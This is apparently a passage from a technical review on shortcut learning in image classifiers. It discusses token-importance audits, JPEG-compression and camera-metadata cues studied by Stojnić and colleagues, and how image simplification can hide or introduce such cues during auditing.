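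Some of the highest scores came from watermarks, which are plausible shortcuts. Many others reflect what the boxes cover more than any shortcut. After ordinary training, the class with the highest average among correctly classified images was "space bar", at 4.99. Its photographs look nearly the same as those of the class "typewriter keyboard", but the box covers only the space bar. In one photograph of rapeseed the box covers a few plants, and in another it covers the whole field. Table-tennis balls can be smaller than a token, so the network can hardly avoid using the surroundings. Kang and colleagues found these causes by examining several hundred images, so the method reduces human work but still requires people to interpret high scores.

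A box also can't reveal a shortcut within the object, such as the size of a follicle. Removing one token at a time can miss redundant cues. If grass fills 80 tokens, removing any one of them will hardly affect a network that relies on grass. The score is therefore better suited to small cues like watermarks than to backgrounds.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the scores against known shortcuts. As a partial check, they added noise either to the core region or to everything else in 4,375 images and compared the effects on the network's confidence. This test and M-TSI agreed 63% to 77% of the time, depending on the network, on whether an image showed a spurious correlation. Two tests can agree that often by chance if both usually give a negative result, so the agreement is only mild support.

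They also applied the method to mammograms, using three transformers they had trained to detect invasive breast masses, with the breast taking the place of the box. In some of the images they show, the most influential tokens lay outside the breast, for example on fatty tissue of the chest. These are good candidates for a shortcut, but they don't report how common such tokens are or whether changing that tissue alters the diagnosis. Someone could test the effect on the diagnosis by editing the tissue in many mammograms, as Weng and colleagues did with pacemakers.

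### Traces of cameras and JPEG compression

All of these audits end with a person looking at a picture. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied cues that people mostly can't see. JPEG settings, sharpening and resizing leave slight traces in the pixels, as do the camera model, exposure and lens settings. Networks can learn these traces if photographs of one class tend to share them.

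In some standard datasets, an image's class is associated with its JPEG settings. Stojnić and colleagues measured this association with Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. They found a value of 0.047 in the usual version of ImageNet and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Networks trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more information about JPEG settings and cameras, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the stronger association is the cause.

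A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG settings and assigned one at random to each ImageNet class. They compressed each training image again, using the setting of its class with probability $p$ and a random setting otherwise, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. As $p$ rose, three things changed:

- A simple linear classifier could read the JPEG setting from the network's features more accurately.
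- Accuracy on the original test images fell, noticeably so only when the link was strong.
- Accuracy rose on test images that had the same link as the training images, so an ordinary held-out test would have hidden the problem.

With $p = 0$, the JPEG setting was almost impossible to read from the network's features, and harder to read than in a network trained on the original ImageNet. This suggests that the weak natural link between JPEG settings and classes in ImageNet has some effect too. Stronger JPEG links made the features more informative about resizing, camera make and aperture as well, though the researchers had not linked any of these to the classes.

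To test whether these traces affect recognition, Stojnić and colleagues labelled each test image by its most similar training images. In one version, training images of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test image, and all others had a different one. In the other version, training images of the correct class had the different setting, and all others had the same setting as the test image. A network unaffected by JPEG settings would be equally accurate in both versions, but the gap in accuracy widened as $p$ rose.

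They found similar effects for cameras in a large collection of captioned web images. For example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. The camera interfered more with networks trained on a subset where topic and camera settings were more strongly linked. Some of these cues are easier to see than the paper's title suggests, since a wide aperture visibly blurs the background.

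### When compression changes the evidence

JPEG traces are a particular problem for input compression because compressing an image can alter the cue the auditor needs to find. In the experiment with 22 settings, suppose that $p$ is 100%. Knowing the setting then narrows 1,000 classes to about 45, which provides about 4.5 of the roughly 10 bits needed to name the class. Stating the setting also takes about 4.5 bits, so an information bottleneck would gain one bit about the label for every bit it keeps about the setting. It should therefore keep the setting whenever the penalty for each bit kept is smaller than the reward for each bit about the label.

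A method based on code length would treat the same cue quite differently. The JPEG setting appears in the pixels as faint patterns over the whole image, which, like static, may take many bits to encode. What happens next depends on the classifier:

- If the visible content is enough for the same answer, the method can delete the traces. The auditor then sees a reasonable picture of the object and learns nothing about the shortcut.
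- If the classifier needs the traces, a method that has to preserve the answer must keep some of them. The auditor can't see them, and would probably credit the answer to whatever is visible, such as a patch of blue.

Compression can also add a cue. Simplified images are smooth, like photographs saved at low JPEG quality, so a network that associates low quality with certain classes might start to favour those classes. Saving the simplified images as JPEG files before classifying them again would also give them all the same new JPEG traces. If the classifier's answer changes, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the simplification had removed something important.

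The same problem affects comparisons of accuracy, such as the one Schirrmeister and colleagues made between SimpleBits and JPEG compression. If JPEG settings predict the class in a dataset, saving every image at the same quality would weaken that link, so part of any drop in accuracy could come from losing the shortcut rather than visible content. Nobody seems to have checked whether this matters for the small images in their experiments.

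When Stojnić and colleagues added blurring to training, networks became much less sensitive to traces of image processing, but their sensitivity to the camera hardly changed. Combining blurring with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both sensitivities. Blurring resembles what simplification does to an image, so an auditor can't assume that a smooth simplified image is free of such traces.

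JPEG settings are easy to test directly, because the same photograph can be saved at several settings without a generative model. If saving at a given setting moves predictions towards the classes that had that setting in training, the network relies on the setting. A general loss of accuracy at low quality would show only that the images have lost detail. Cameras are harder to test, because the auditor needs matching photographs from different devices. Before running any network, an auditor can also measure the association between labels and file metadata, as Stojnić and colleagues did, if the files still have their metadata.
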